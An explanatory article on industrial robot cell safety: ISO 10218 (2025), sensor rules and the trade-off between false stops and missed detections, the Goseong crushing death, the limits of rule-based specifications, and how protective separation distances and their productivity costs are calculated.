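# Safety rules for factory robots: why lists of "if this is sensed, do that" fail to keep people safe, whether strict or lenient

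## What a robot cell is and how its safety rules work

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that welds, paints, assembles or stacks goods in a factory. Many of these arms are strong enough to kill a person, and an ordinary one cannot tell a person from a box. Factories therefore surround them with barriers and sensors. Short rules tie sensor readings to actions, such as "if something interrupts this light beam, stop the arm." A *stimulus-response rule* like this uses no model of what is happening on the floor, so it can stop the robot when nobody is in danger or let it run when somebody is. Engineers can fairly easily reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other, but eliminating both is much harder, and adding more rules helps less than one might expect.

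### The arm and how it injures people

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), one half of the main international standard on the subject, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes. An axis is one direction in which the machine can move or turn. The definition also includes the controller, which is the computer that drives the motors, and the means of programming it, usually a handheld unit called a teach pendant. The tool attached to the arm's wrist, such as a gripper, welding torch or drill, is called an end-effector.

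The energy in a blow from such an arm grows with the arm's mass and with the square of its speed. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the limits within which ISO now puts an arm in a special class for weak machines. Its moving parts may weigh no more than 10 kg, its tool may travel no faster than 250 mm/s, and it may press with no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. At those limits the moving arm carries about 0.3 joules. If 200 kg of metal and cargo travels at 1.5 m/s, it carries 225 joules, about 700 times as much.

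Being crushed by a robot can be worse than being struck by one. Someone hit in open space is knocked aside and the contact ends quickly, but someone with a wall or machine frame behind them cannot move away, and the motors keep pushing. An arm that can lift 100 kg can press with about 1,000 newtons, twenty times the limit for the weak class. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page of references from the US workplace safety regulator, summarises a 1984 case in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and the robot pinned the worker against a steel "safety pole".

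People also misjudge what the arm will do next. An arm that has stood still for a minute may be waiting for a part. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the robot chapter of the agency's technical manual, says that programs often contain movements that rarely happen, and that one program can call another with a different speed or position.

### The parts of a cell

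A *robot cell* consists of the arm and its tool, the workpieces, the surrounding machinery, the safeguards, and the floor space they occupy. It doesn't need a fence. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea, chair of the ISO working group behind the standard, explains that "cell" means only that the installation protects people from its risks, whether by a fence, by scanners and light curtains, or by safety functions inside the robot.

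Most large robot arms stand behind a fence, which works without sensing anything. But goods must go in and out, and people must get in to clear jams, so every fence has openings, and each opening has a sensor. A gate has an interlock, a switch that signals the controller as soon as the gate opens. Where pallets pass through all day, a gate would get in the way, so the usual choice is a light curtain, a row of parallel beams between two posts. A laser scanner covers open floor. It sweeps a beam across a flat plane, often at about shin height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. An engineer marks a *protective field* on the scanner's map of the floor, and the robot stops if the scanner detects any object in that zone. Some cells also have pressure-sensitive mats.

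The signals go to the safety-related part of the control system, which the standards hold to stricter design and testing requirements than the rest. Each job this part does to protect people, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, is a *safety function*. If a safety function fails, the risk of injury goes up. A *protective stop* is the automatic halt that a safeguard triggers, and it allows work to resume in an orderly way afterwards. The emergency stop, by contrast, depends on a person noticing trouble and being able to reach the red button.

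IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, compares the emergency stop with the protective stop. The emergency stop must end every hazardous function of the machine, while the protective stop must end only those that the protective device is meant to control. Yet the protective stop has the higher default reliability grade, level d rather than level c on a scale from a to e. This seems right, because people rely on the protective stop for their safety every time they walk through the gate, while the emergency stop is a fallback.

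### An example cell

Take a cell that stacks boxes. A conveyor brings them in, an arm lifts them onto a pallet, and from time to time somebody comes to take the full pallet away, pick up a fallen box or look at a fault. A fence runs round most of it, with an interlocked gate for maintenance. A light curtain guards the pallet opening, and a scanner watches the floor nearby. Five numbers describe the cell well enough for most purposes:

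| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of the arm | 1.5 m/s | About a brisk walking pace |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | From the moment a sensor could register a person to the moment the arm begins to brake |
| Braking | 5 m/s² | The arm loses 5 m/s of speed per second, so a stop from full speed takes 0.3 s |
| Allowance | 0.2 m | Extra distance for sensor error and for a hand that reaches ahead of the body |
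| Approaches by people | 10 an hour | 80 in an eight-hour shift |

The figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A real cell needs measured values, especially for stopping, and a heavier load or worn brakes will change them.

### Rules and the two ways they go wrong

Written out, the safety rules of this cell might look like the first two columns below.

| Sensed condition | Action | What the designer takes the condition to mean |
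|---|---|---|
| The gate switch opens | Protective stop | Someone is going in |
| Something interrupts the light curtain | Protective stop | Someone is walking or reaching through |
| Something enters the scanner's outer zone | Slow down | Someone is coming closer |
| Something enters the protective field | Protective stop | Someone could soon touch the arm |
| All zones are clear and someone presses reset | Allow restart | The cell is empty |

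Only the first two columns exist in the controller. The third is what the designer assumed, and accidents happen when that assumption is false. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot returned to its programmed path and struck the worker. This could have happened without any component failing. Somebody had assumed that a clear beam meant the cell was safe, but the beam was clear because the worker in the cell had just cleaned the reflector.

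This was a *missed detection*, meaning that a person was in danger and the sensors did not detect them. The safety-pole accident may have been another. OSHA's list of possible causes for what appears to be the same accident includes perimeter guarding so poor that a worker could walk in without triggering a protective stop. In the box-stacking cell, a missed detection could happen if somebody climbed in over the conveyor, above the plane that the scanner sweeps.

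The opposite error is a *false stop*, a protective stop when nobody was in danger. For example, someone walking down the aisle crosses the corner of the protective field, or loose plastic wrap drifts through the light curtain. The arm halts with a box in its gripper, and somebody has to check the cell and press reset.

Most sensor settings reduce one kind of error, missed people or unnecessary stops, by increasing the other. A protective field drawn half a metre wider detects an approaching person sooner, but it also detects everyone who is only passing. If the scanner is set to ignore objects below a certain size, plastic wrap will no longer stop the arm, but a hand may not either. Some people produce a faint or brief signal and some objects produce a strong one, so no threshold on the signal alone can separate them. An engineer adjusting an installed sensor is therefore mostly choosing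 which error to have more of, although a better sensor can reduce both.

A *cautious design* is a set of rules tuned to stop the robot whenever a person might be present, which causes many false stops. A *permissive design* is tuned to keep the robot working, which causes more missed detections. A cautious design may not stay cautious for long, because people notice false stops more than missed detections. Everybody on the shift sees a false stop, and the production figures record it. A missed detection usually leaves no trace, because most of the time the arm is somewhere else and the person walks out without knowing. So nearly all the complaints that reach the engineer are about too many stops. A cell that stops every few minutes also puts workers under time pressure, which OSHA counts among the sources of robot hazards because people in a hurry to resume work skip steps and overlook colleagues.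 Under that pressure, someone may relax the settings or find a way around the sensor.

### The order in which engineers reduce risk

Stimulus-response rules belong to the second of three steps in making a robot cell safe, so every one of them deals with a danger that the designer has decided to leave in place. Engineers are supposed to start by trying to remove the hazard, for example by moving a post against which the arm could crush someone, choosing a lighter or slower arm, or laying out the work so that nobody has to go in. They then use fences, gates and sensors to guard against the hazards they cannot remove. Warning signs, written procedures, training and protective clothing come last. Under this method, as OSHA describes it, most of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer and on the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, and the employer comes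 last. Removing the hazard comes first because it protects people whatever a sensor registers, while a warning works only if somebody heeds it. There are exceptions, such as hot surfaces, where good gloves may be the best protection available.

### ISO 10218 and its 2025 revision

The ISO 10218 standard governs all this. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell. Both date from February 2025 and replace the 2011 editions. According to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), experts from more than 20 countries spent nearly eight years on the revision.

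The most striking change is in the number of safety functions. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required "just a few", Nelson Shea writes, and the new one requires more than 20. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes functions such as emergency and protective stops, a restart interlock, speed limit monitoring, a monitored standstill in which the arm holds still under power, and limits on the time and distance the arm needs to stop. There is also a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, which IBF Solutions says is partly meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop.

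The revision added fewer new protections than the increase from a few to twenty suggests. According to Nelson Shea, it mostly makes explicit what a careful reader could already infer from the old text, and manufacturers already offered some of the newly required functions. But she adds that every manufacturer must now close gaps to meet the new requirements.

The old edition also required the same reliability from nearly every safety function. The new one sets a default grade for each function, and a designer who wants to use a different grade must carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. Part 1 now puts the weak arms described above in Class I and all others in Class II, and sets lower requirements for the controls of Class I arms. Both parts now include requirements for cybersecurity and for applications in which people and robots share a space. The shared-space requirements used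 to be in a separate document.

ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" for robots that share a space with people, on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. Even a gentle robot arm is dangerous when it holds a blade. OSHA likewise warns that robots with a payload of only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications.

ISO standards are voluntary, but laws rely on them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts on 7 September 2026, so a builder who follows them is now presumed to meet the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive that they cover. A new regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, and the list lapses the same day. The United States has its own version of the standard, and Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that it now includes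 a third part for users of robot cells.

Part 2 has grown most. According to IDEC, which makes safety components, it has three times as many pages as in 2011, and its list of significant hazards has grown from three pages to eight. Even so, ISO states in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide a list of all significant hazards", because the sources of danger are so often specific to one installation. Two cells of the same kind can carry quite different risks. For example, one robot may handle a small load that can do harm, such as a hot metal bolt, while the other handles a large but harmless box of paper tissues.

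## Turning "do not kill anyone" into conditions a machine can check

The rules in a robot cell exist so that the robot never kills or injures anyone, but no sensor can measure that, and once a death can be observed, it is too late to prevent it. Engineers therefore replace the goal with conditions that a controller can check while the arm is moving. An exact, checkable statement of what a system must and must not do is called a *specification*. Getting from the goal to a specification takes several steps, and each changes the meaning a little.

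### From a death to an object on the floor

For the box-stacking cell, the steps might look like this:

1. The robot kills nobody.
2. No moving part with harmful energy hits a person.
3. The arm is at rest before a person reaches it.
4. The arm stops if anything is in the protective field.

The second condition limits energy, a physical cause of death, instead of forbidding death itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for proving mathematically that AI systems are safe, points out that a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. It adds that neither is easy to define in general, though harm can sometimes be defined for a particular setting. In a factory, energy is a workable stand-in for harm because an engineer knows how heavy the arm is and how fast it moves. But limiting the arm's energy doesn't prevent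 every death, since a slow arm with almost no energy of motion can still crush a worker against a wall. A 10 kg box that slips from the gripper 1.5 m above the floor lands with about 150 joules, even if the arm is standing still. The condition also rules out some harmless contact, because an energy limit low enough to protect an eye forbids a nudge to the thigh that would barely leave a bruise.

With the third condition, the engineer no longer has to work out how much energy hurts which part of the body, because an arm that isn't moving can't hit anybody. But the arm may never touch anyone while it moves, however gently. An arm moving at 1 cm/s has to stop, and so does one that is swinging away from the person. The condition also misses some dangers. "Before a person reaches it" covers people who walk in from outside, but not somebody who was already next to the arm when it started. And if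 the arm stops after it has pinned someone, they stay pinned.

The fourth condition changes the most, because it no longer mentions a person. The controller checks whether anything is in a zone on the floor. The engineer set the edge of that zone once, in advance, by calculating from how fast people walk and how quickly the arm brakes. If someone runs, or leans in above the scanner's plane, the assumptions behind the calculation fail, and the controller gets no signal that they have failed. Every stray box in the zone also stops the arm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification about harm needs a model of the surroundings, from which one can work out whether a given action is likely to hurt someone. The designer of a robot cell uses such a model to draw the zone, but only the zone goes into the controller.

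Each condition is stricter than the one before in some ways, which can cause false stops, but it also permits some danger that the previous one ruled out. Meeting the last condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the first is met. For example, an inspector could put a test object in the protective field a hundred times and see the arm stop every time, without learning whether it would stop for a person who climbs in over the conveyor.

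### The death in Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man in his forties at a plant in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the plant packs bell peppers and other vegetables for export, and the robot was one of two there that lift boxes onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots. Sensor problems had delayed his test run of the robot by two days, from 6 November, as The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (2023) reports. He was checking the sensor before that run when the arm gripped him and pressed his upper body against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. He died after an ambulance took him to hospital.

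The police first believed that the sensor had mistaken the man for a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported this account, and The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported that the robot had apparently failed to tell him from the boxes it was handling. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023).

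Two days after the accident, police officials gave a different explanation. Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station, told reporters that the robot was "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced one with artificial intelligence. Another official, who was unnamed, said its sensors were built to identify boxes. Security video showed the man moving near the robot while holding a box, which had probably triggered the arm. The official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine wasn't sophisticated enough. The police were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed, but they thought human error more likely, according to Kim's fuller report for the Associated Press, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

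The two explanations call for different remedies. A better sensor might have saved the man if this one mistakenly identified him as a box. But if it correctly detected the box he was holding, even a perfect box detector would have sent the arm to the same place, because the robot was following a rule like "if there is a box here, grip it", which has no condition about people. "Human error" also seems an odd description of carrying a box near a box sensor, since that is an obvious way to test it, although neither official explained why he was carrying the box.

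The officials also did not describe the plant's safeguards. A gate interlock that kept the arm still while someone was inside could have protected him whatever the box sensor registered. But checking a sensor often means standing where the machine acts on its signal. The accident study *재해사례연구 기계분야* describes a South Korean worker who was killed in 2002 while checking a proximity sensor on a press, when a robot that moved parts between presses started up.

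### Two situations with the same reading

If the second explanation is right, the Goseong robot's sensor gave the same signal for a box on the conveyor and a box in a man's hands. The arm should have gripped the first box and kept away from the second. A stimulus-response rule always gives the same response to the same signal, so no rule based on that signal alone could have got both right.

A set of such rules amounts to a table that gives an action for every possible sensor reading. Let r(s) be the reading that the sensors produce in situation s, and a(r) the action that the table gives for reading r. The robot's action in situation s is then a(r(s)). Suppose that two situations, s₁ and s₂, produce the same reading, so that r(s₁) = r(s₂). Then a(r(s₁)) = a(r(s₂)), and the robot does the same thing in both. If it should stop in one and keep working in the other, it will be wrong in one of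 them. This is true whatever the table contains and however long it is.

Suppose somebody in the box-stacking cell leaves a pallet on a low trolley, with one of its legs in the plane that the scanner sweeps. The scanner registers an object 12 cm wide at a distance of 1.6 m. Later somebody takes the trolley away, and a worker crouches in the same spot to pick up a fallen box. One shin faces the scanner and hides the other, so the scanner again registers an object 12 cm wide at 1.6 m.

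| What is there | Right action | If the rule is "stop" | If the rule is "keep running" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet leg | Keep running | False stop | Correct |
| Crouching worker | Stop | Correct | Missed detection |

A cautious rule stops the robot for this reading, and a permissive rule lets it keep running. If the reading comes up 200 times in a month, and 199 of those are pallet legs and one is a worker, the cautious rule causes 199 false stops. The permissive rule causes none, but it keeps the arm running with the worker in its path.

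Adding more rules does not help. The cell's rules depend on five yes-or-no conditions, including the gate switch and the reset button, so a table of 2⁵ = 32 rows covers every possible combination. Any further rule would repeat or contradict one of those rows.

A controller can better tell a worker from a pallet leg if it looks at the last minute of readings and not just the latest one, because a pallet leg stands still for an hour and a worker does not. But the two can still produce the same readings for a whole minute. The controller also has no record of an object that has just appeared, and the arm needs half a second to react and brake, so it can't wait a minute to see whether the object moves.

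An engineer can avoid this conclusion only by changing one of the conditions it depends on. A second scanner at waist height might produce different readings for the pallet leg and the worker, although there will be other objects it can't distinguish from a person. Keeping trolleys out of the zone would make stopping the right response whenever the reading occurs. And if the arm were too weak to hurt anyone, it could safely keep running in both cases.

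### Exceptions that nobody has thought of

The same-reading argument would hold even if the designer knew every situation that could arise. No designer does, and this causes a separate difficulty, which John McCarthy called the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980), an early paper on how computers might reason with common sense. Fully stating when an action will succeed seems to require an impractical number of conditions. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however many conditions you add, someone will be able to think of another.

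McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. Finally somebody tells him the intended answer, and he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

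The last rule of the box-stacking cell allows a restart when all the zones are clear and someone presses reset. A critic might point out that a worker could be kneeling between the scanner's zone and the arm. If a designer added a sensor there, the critic would then ask about somebody standing on the conveyor. ISO similarly concedes that nobody can list every significant hazard of a robot cell.

McCarthy proposed stating that a boat will get people across a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming that nothing does except what follows from the known facts. If somebody then mentions a leak, the conclusion that the boat will get them across no longer follows, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. He warned that this reasoning is safe in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, but is a guess at a real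 river, where a sensible person would look at the boat. A robot cell relies on the same guess, because its controller responds to an unreported danger exactly as it does to no danger, and nothing prompts a second look unless someone designs a check into the cell.

Many safety circuits stop the arm by default, so that a broken wire has the same effect as an open gate. This protects well against sensors that fail, but not against conditions that nobody thought of, because the arm may run as soon as all the listed conditions hold. Probabilities don't solve the problem either. McCarthy notes that people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of the sea monster, let alone estimated how likely it is. A risk assessment has the same limit, since a team can't judge it unlikely that someone will stand on the conveyor unless one of them has imagined it.

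### Asimov's First Law as a specification

Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the best-known attempt to govern robots by a few general rules, come from fiction. Asimov formulated them in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, according to Clarke, and they first appeared in print in the story "Runaround". The First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and also forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction. It is roughly the first condition in the chain above with a duty to rescue added, and it still has to be translated into conditions a machine can check. *Beyond Asimov*, which proposes alternative laws for real robots, attributes the difficulty partly to the limits of physical machines that act with few resources in uncertain, changing situations.

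Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the law into something a computer could check. They worked with planners, programs that choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Their main tool was the constraint dont-disturb(C), which a plan satisfies if everything that met condition C at the start still meets it after every action. In their example, a software agent must free up disk space without deleting files that have no backup. For a robot arm, C might be "x is unhurt or x is not a person", which would forbid any movement that hurts an unhurt person.

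Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it quickly compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner may be able to avoid the damage, for example by backing up the file first. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, "restore", which lets the agent disturb something as long as it puts it right by the end. Dont-disturb constraints override direct orders, just as Asimov's First Law overrides the Second, and direct orders override restore constraints.

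This is a real specification, but its guarantee holds only if the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, nobody else changes anything, and every action has entirely predictable effects. On a factory floor, a worker hidden behind a pallet breaks the first assumption, and anyone who walks in breaks the second. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and ended by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also left open whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

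They only sketched the second half of Asimov's law, which covers inaction. They feared that an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. A very cautiously designed robot that spends the shift stopped behaves in much the same way.

Weld and Etzioni also considered carefully engineering how a simple reactive machine interacts with its surroundings, without having it reason about harm, which is close to what factories do. They rejected this approach because an engineer would have to redo the work for every goal the agent might have, and again for every user with a different idea of harm. These are good objections for a general-purpose assistant, but they matter much less for an arm that stacks boxes all day in one place, which helps explain why such simple rules have worked as well as they have in factories.

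### What a theorem about rulebooks does and does not cover

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved a limit on what safety rules can do. In the proof, a gatekeeper reads a computer program and decides whether it may run. A program counts as safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper may use any finite set of rules, provided that a machine can check the evidence for each approval in a finite time. Any such rulebook that approves every safe program also approves an unsafe one.

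The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish. For any calculation, we can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe only if the calculation never ends. A rulebook that approved all the safe programs and no others would therefore identify every calculation that never ends, which Turing showed is impossible. Unsafe programs are easier to detect, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see the forbidden action.

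Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't approve. The program searches the rulebook for its own approval, performs the forbidden action if it finds that approval, and otherwise does nothing. Approval would make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never approves unsafe programs can't approve it. The program therefore does nothing, which makes it safe. It needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook.

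It is still possible to check a robot cell's controller, because the theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory, and a controller has a finite number of states. If a program with m bits of memory, running on its own, has not performed the forbidden action within 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. Running it for 2ᵐ steps therefore shows whether it will ever perform the action. For 20 bits this takes about a million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. For 100 bits it would take about 10³⁰ steps, and Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs no checker that is always right can be much faster.

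Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them to defeat the checker. In a test on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that running each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose true status he could establish. He also tested a crude rule that approves only systems containing no forbidden action anywhere. It never approved an unsafe system, but like a cautious design it also rejected safe ones, approving just 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

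An engineer can therefore prove that the controller's program commands a stop whenever the scanner reports an object. But checking the controller can't prove that the scanner reports an object whenever a person is there, because the person is not one of the controller's states. Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle in his theorem "computational, not informational". His gatekeeper can read the whole program but can't always finish the calculation. A robot cell's controller has the opposite problem, which is missing information. If a pallet leg and a shin produce the same reading, even unlimited computing power could not distinguish them.

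### Counting every object as a person

Engineers can answer much of this by pointing out that a safety rule doesn't need a definition of "human" if it treats every object as one. The arm then stops whether it senses a worker, a box or a bird.

The reply works well for a closed fence. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, contrasts traditional robots, which cages and cells separate from workers, with newer ones that share a space with people. Nothing should come through the gate of a cage while the arm is running, so the robot should stop whenever the gate opens, whoever or whatever opened it. Two situations can still produce the same reading, but both now require a stop, so the same-reading argument does not apply. False stops are also few, because people seldom open the gate without meaning to go in.

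It works badly when the job involves moving objects through the protective field. Suppose twelve pallets an hour pass through the light curtain of the box-stacking cell, and each time somebody needs a minute to check the cell and press reset. The arm then stands still for a fifth of its working time. Rubbish also causes stops. At a bottling plant where a driverless forklift killed a worker in 2015, strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the vehicles' sensors, according to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018).

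The usual answer is *muting*, a planned, temporary suspension of the safeguard to let a pallet through. But the controller must then recognise a pallet, and a worker who walks in close behind one may produce the same signal. The designer must again distinguish people from objects, which counting everything as a person was supposed to make unnecessary.

Designers also can't apply the reply to the arm's own work, because a robot that stacks boxes has to move towards a box and close its gripper on it. If it treated every box as a person, it would never pick one up. To keep people safe at the pick-up point, where the man in Goseong was standing, designers need another rule that keeps the arm still while anyone is near.

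A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the opening. If single boxes come in through a long, low tunnel over the conveyor that a person can't fit through, the system needs no rule there for telling boxes from people. The pallets are harder because a loaded pallet is bigger than a person, so any opening it can leave through is also large enough for a worker to enter.

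## How far away the robot must stop, and what the distance costs

The box-stacking arm stops when something enters its protective field, so an engineer must set the field's edge far enough away that the arm is at rest before a person can reach it. *Speed and separation monitoring* means slowing or stopping a robot according to its distance from people. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that gives the robot enough time to stop before they can reach it.

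### Adding up the distance

Suppose a worker and the arm are moving straight towards each other when the worker crosses the edge of the field. The arm continues at top speed for 0.2 s while the scanner registers a leg, the controller processes the signal and the brakes engage. In that time it travels 0.30 m. It then takes 0.3 s to stop, averaging half its top speed, and travels another 0.225 m. The worker, who may not have noticed the arm, keeps walking for the whole half second and covers 0.80 m at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed designers normally assume. The allowance for sensor error and for a hand ahead of the body adds 0.20 m. The edge of the field therefore has to be 1.525 m from the arm.

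Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the same sum as a formula:

R = v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

R is the distance, v is the arm's speed, v_h is the walking speed, t_r is the reaction time, a is the braking rate and C is the allowance. The table gives the result for three arm speeds, with all distances in metres.

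| Arm speed | Person walks | Arm moves before braking | Arm moves while braking | Allowance | Distance R | Area of a circle of that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 7.3 m² |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 2.9 m² |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.4 m² |

At each speed, the person's walking accounts for more than half the distance, which limits how much better brakes can shorten it. Even if the arm stopped instantly when its brakes engaged, the cell would need 0.82 m at full speed, because the person and arm would still move toward each other during the reaction time. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.31 m.

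If wear halves the braking rate, the required distance grows to 2.23 m. A scanner's field drawn when the brakes were new is then 0.7 m too small, even though the scanner and the controller would both pass an inspection.

If the arm is treated as a single moving point, halving its speed cuts the area of the circle by three fifths. But a fixed field has to allow for everywhere the arm can be. If the arm reaches 1.5 m from its base and the engineer simply adds that to both distances, the areas become 28.7 and 19.1 m², and halving the speed cuts the area by only a third.

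### How the standards state it

The fuller version of the formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, it filled a gap in the 2011 robot standard, which had not dealt with people and robots sharing a space. It adds up six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

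The first three terms are the distances covered by the person, by the robot before it brakes, and by the robot while it brakes. C is how far a part of the body can get into the sensed area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form, in which each of the first three terms is an integral, which adds up the actual speed from moment to moment. If the person walks at a constant speed and the arm brakes steadily, the integrals reduce to the terms of the short formula. The short formula has a single allowance, C, which also covers the sensor's uncertainty.

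Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the six terms for a KUKA arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The arm took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop. The person's movement accounted for 0.85 m, the robot's for 0.10 m before braking and 0.22 m during it, and the uncertainty in the robot's position for 0.1 mm, for a total of 1.17 m. They calculated the braking distance from the arm's average speed, as the short formula does, and called this a slight departure from the specification's "very conservative demands". Using the arm's top speed instead would raise the braking term to 0.43 m and the total to 1.38 m.

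A more general standard, ISO 13855, covers where to place safeguards on machines of all kinds. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 feasibility study, gives its basic formula as S = K·T + C, where S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, and T is the total time to stop. For a light curtain that can detect an object d millimetres wide, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects must therefore sit an extra 128 mm away, because fingers can get through before they block a beam.

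This formula has no term for the robot's movement because S is measured from the sensor to the edge of the zone where the machine can do harm, not to the arm's current position. With the box-stacking cell's walking speed, timings and allowance, it gives 1.0 m, which is the earlier 1.525 m minus the arm's 0.525 m of travel. The formula fails if the danger zone can move, as it does when a humanoid robot walks towards the curtain.

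The 2025 revision of ISO's Part 2 took in most of ISO/TS 15066 and put the separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to follow the annex too. Bajrami and colleagues describe the new calculation as a refinement of the old one.

Part 2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, although the current edition (2024) appeared three months before Part 2 did. Under Part 2's own terms, only the cited edition applies. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the 2024 edition is stricter in some areas and uses a more complex calculation. A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over the general one, so a builder who follows Part 2 exactly uses the older edition.

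### Large fields, small fields and lost time

The formula can also be solved for the fastest speed the arm may move with a field of a given size. In the box-stacking cell, a field of 1.0 m permits 0.8 m/s, and a field of 0.52 m permits no movement at all. A larger field lets the arm work faster, but it may extend into an aisle where passers-by keep stopping the arm. Bajrami and colleagues found that on the factory floor this trade-off between speed and interruptions mattered more than any excess caution left in the formula.

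Harder braking shortens the stopping distance, but only up to a point. To keep its full speed in a field of 1.2 m, the arm would have to brake at 9.3 m/s² instead of 5. That is nearly the acceleration of a falling object, and a box held by suction might come loose and keep moving. The limit is lower with heavy loads, because the drive train, the workpiece and whatever holds it must all withstand the braking force.

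To choose between fields, Bajrami and colleagues add up two costs:

cost = c_s·λ + c_p(1 − v/v_nom)

λ is the rate at which people would trigger stops with a given field, c_s is the time lost to each stop, v is the speed the field permits and v_nom the arm's normal speed. The constant c_p sets the price of moving slowly. Suppose that each stop in the box-stacking cell costs a minute, and that every tenth of full speed given up costs two minutes an hour. Suppose also that all ten people who approach in an hour enter the largest field, five enter the middle one and three the smallest, and that beside a busy aisle there are three times as many of each. These counts are invented, but they show how the sum works.

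| Field | Permitted speed | Minutes lost an hour, quiet aisle | Minutes lost an hour, busy aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 m | 1.5 m/s | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.20 m | 1.08 m/s | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| 0.97 m | 0.75 m/s | 13.0 | 19.0 |

For the same robot and the same rules, the largest field is best beside the quiet aisle and the smallest is best beside the busy one. All three fields satisfy the separation formula, so the calculation treats all three as safe and compares only lost time. It also leaves out how workers react to frequent stops.

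A few metres of fence between the aisle and the cell might work better than all three. Passers-by would no longer enter the field, and the arm could run at full speed.

### Choosing a field from camera records

The number of passers-by is the only unknown quantity in this sum when a cell is new. Bajrami and colleagues at a Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart tried to measure it. They mounted a depth camera in each of two working cells at two companies and recorded where people stood and walked over several production shifts. Software estimated each person's posture, projected their position onto the floor and classified them as working at the cell or passing through.

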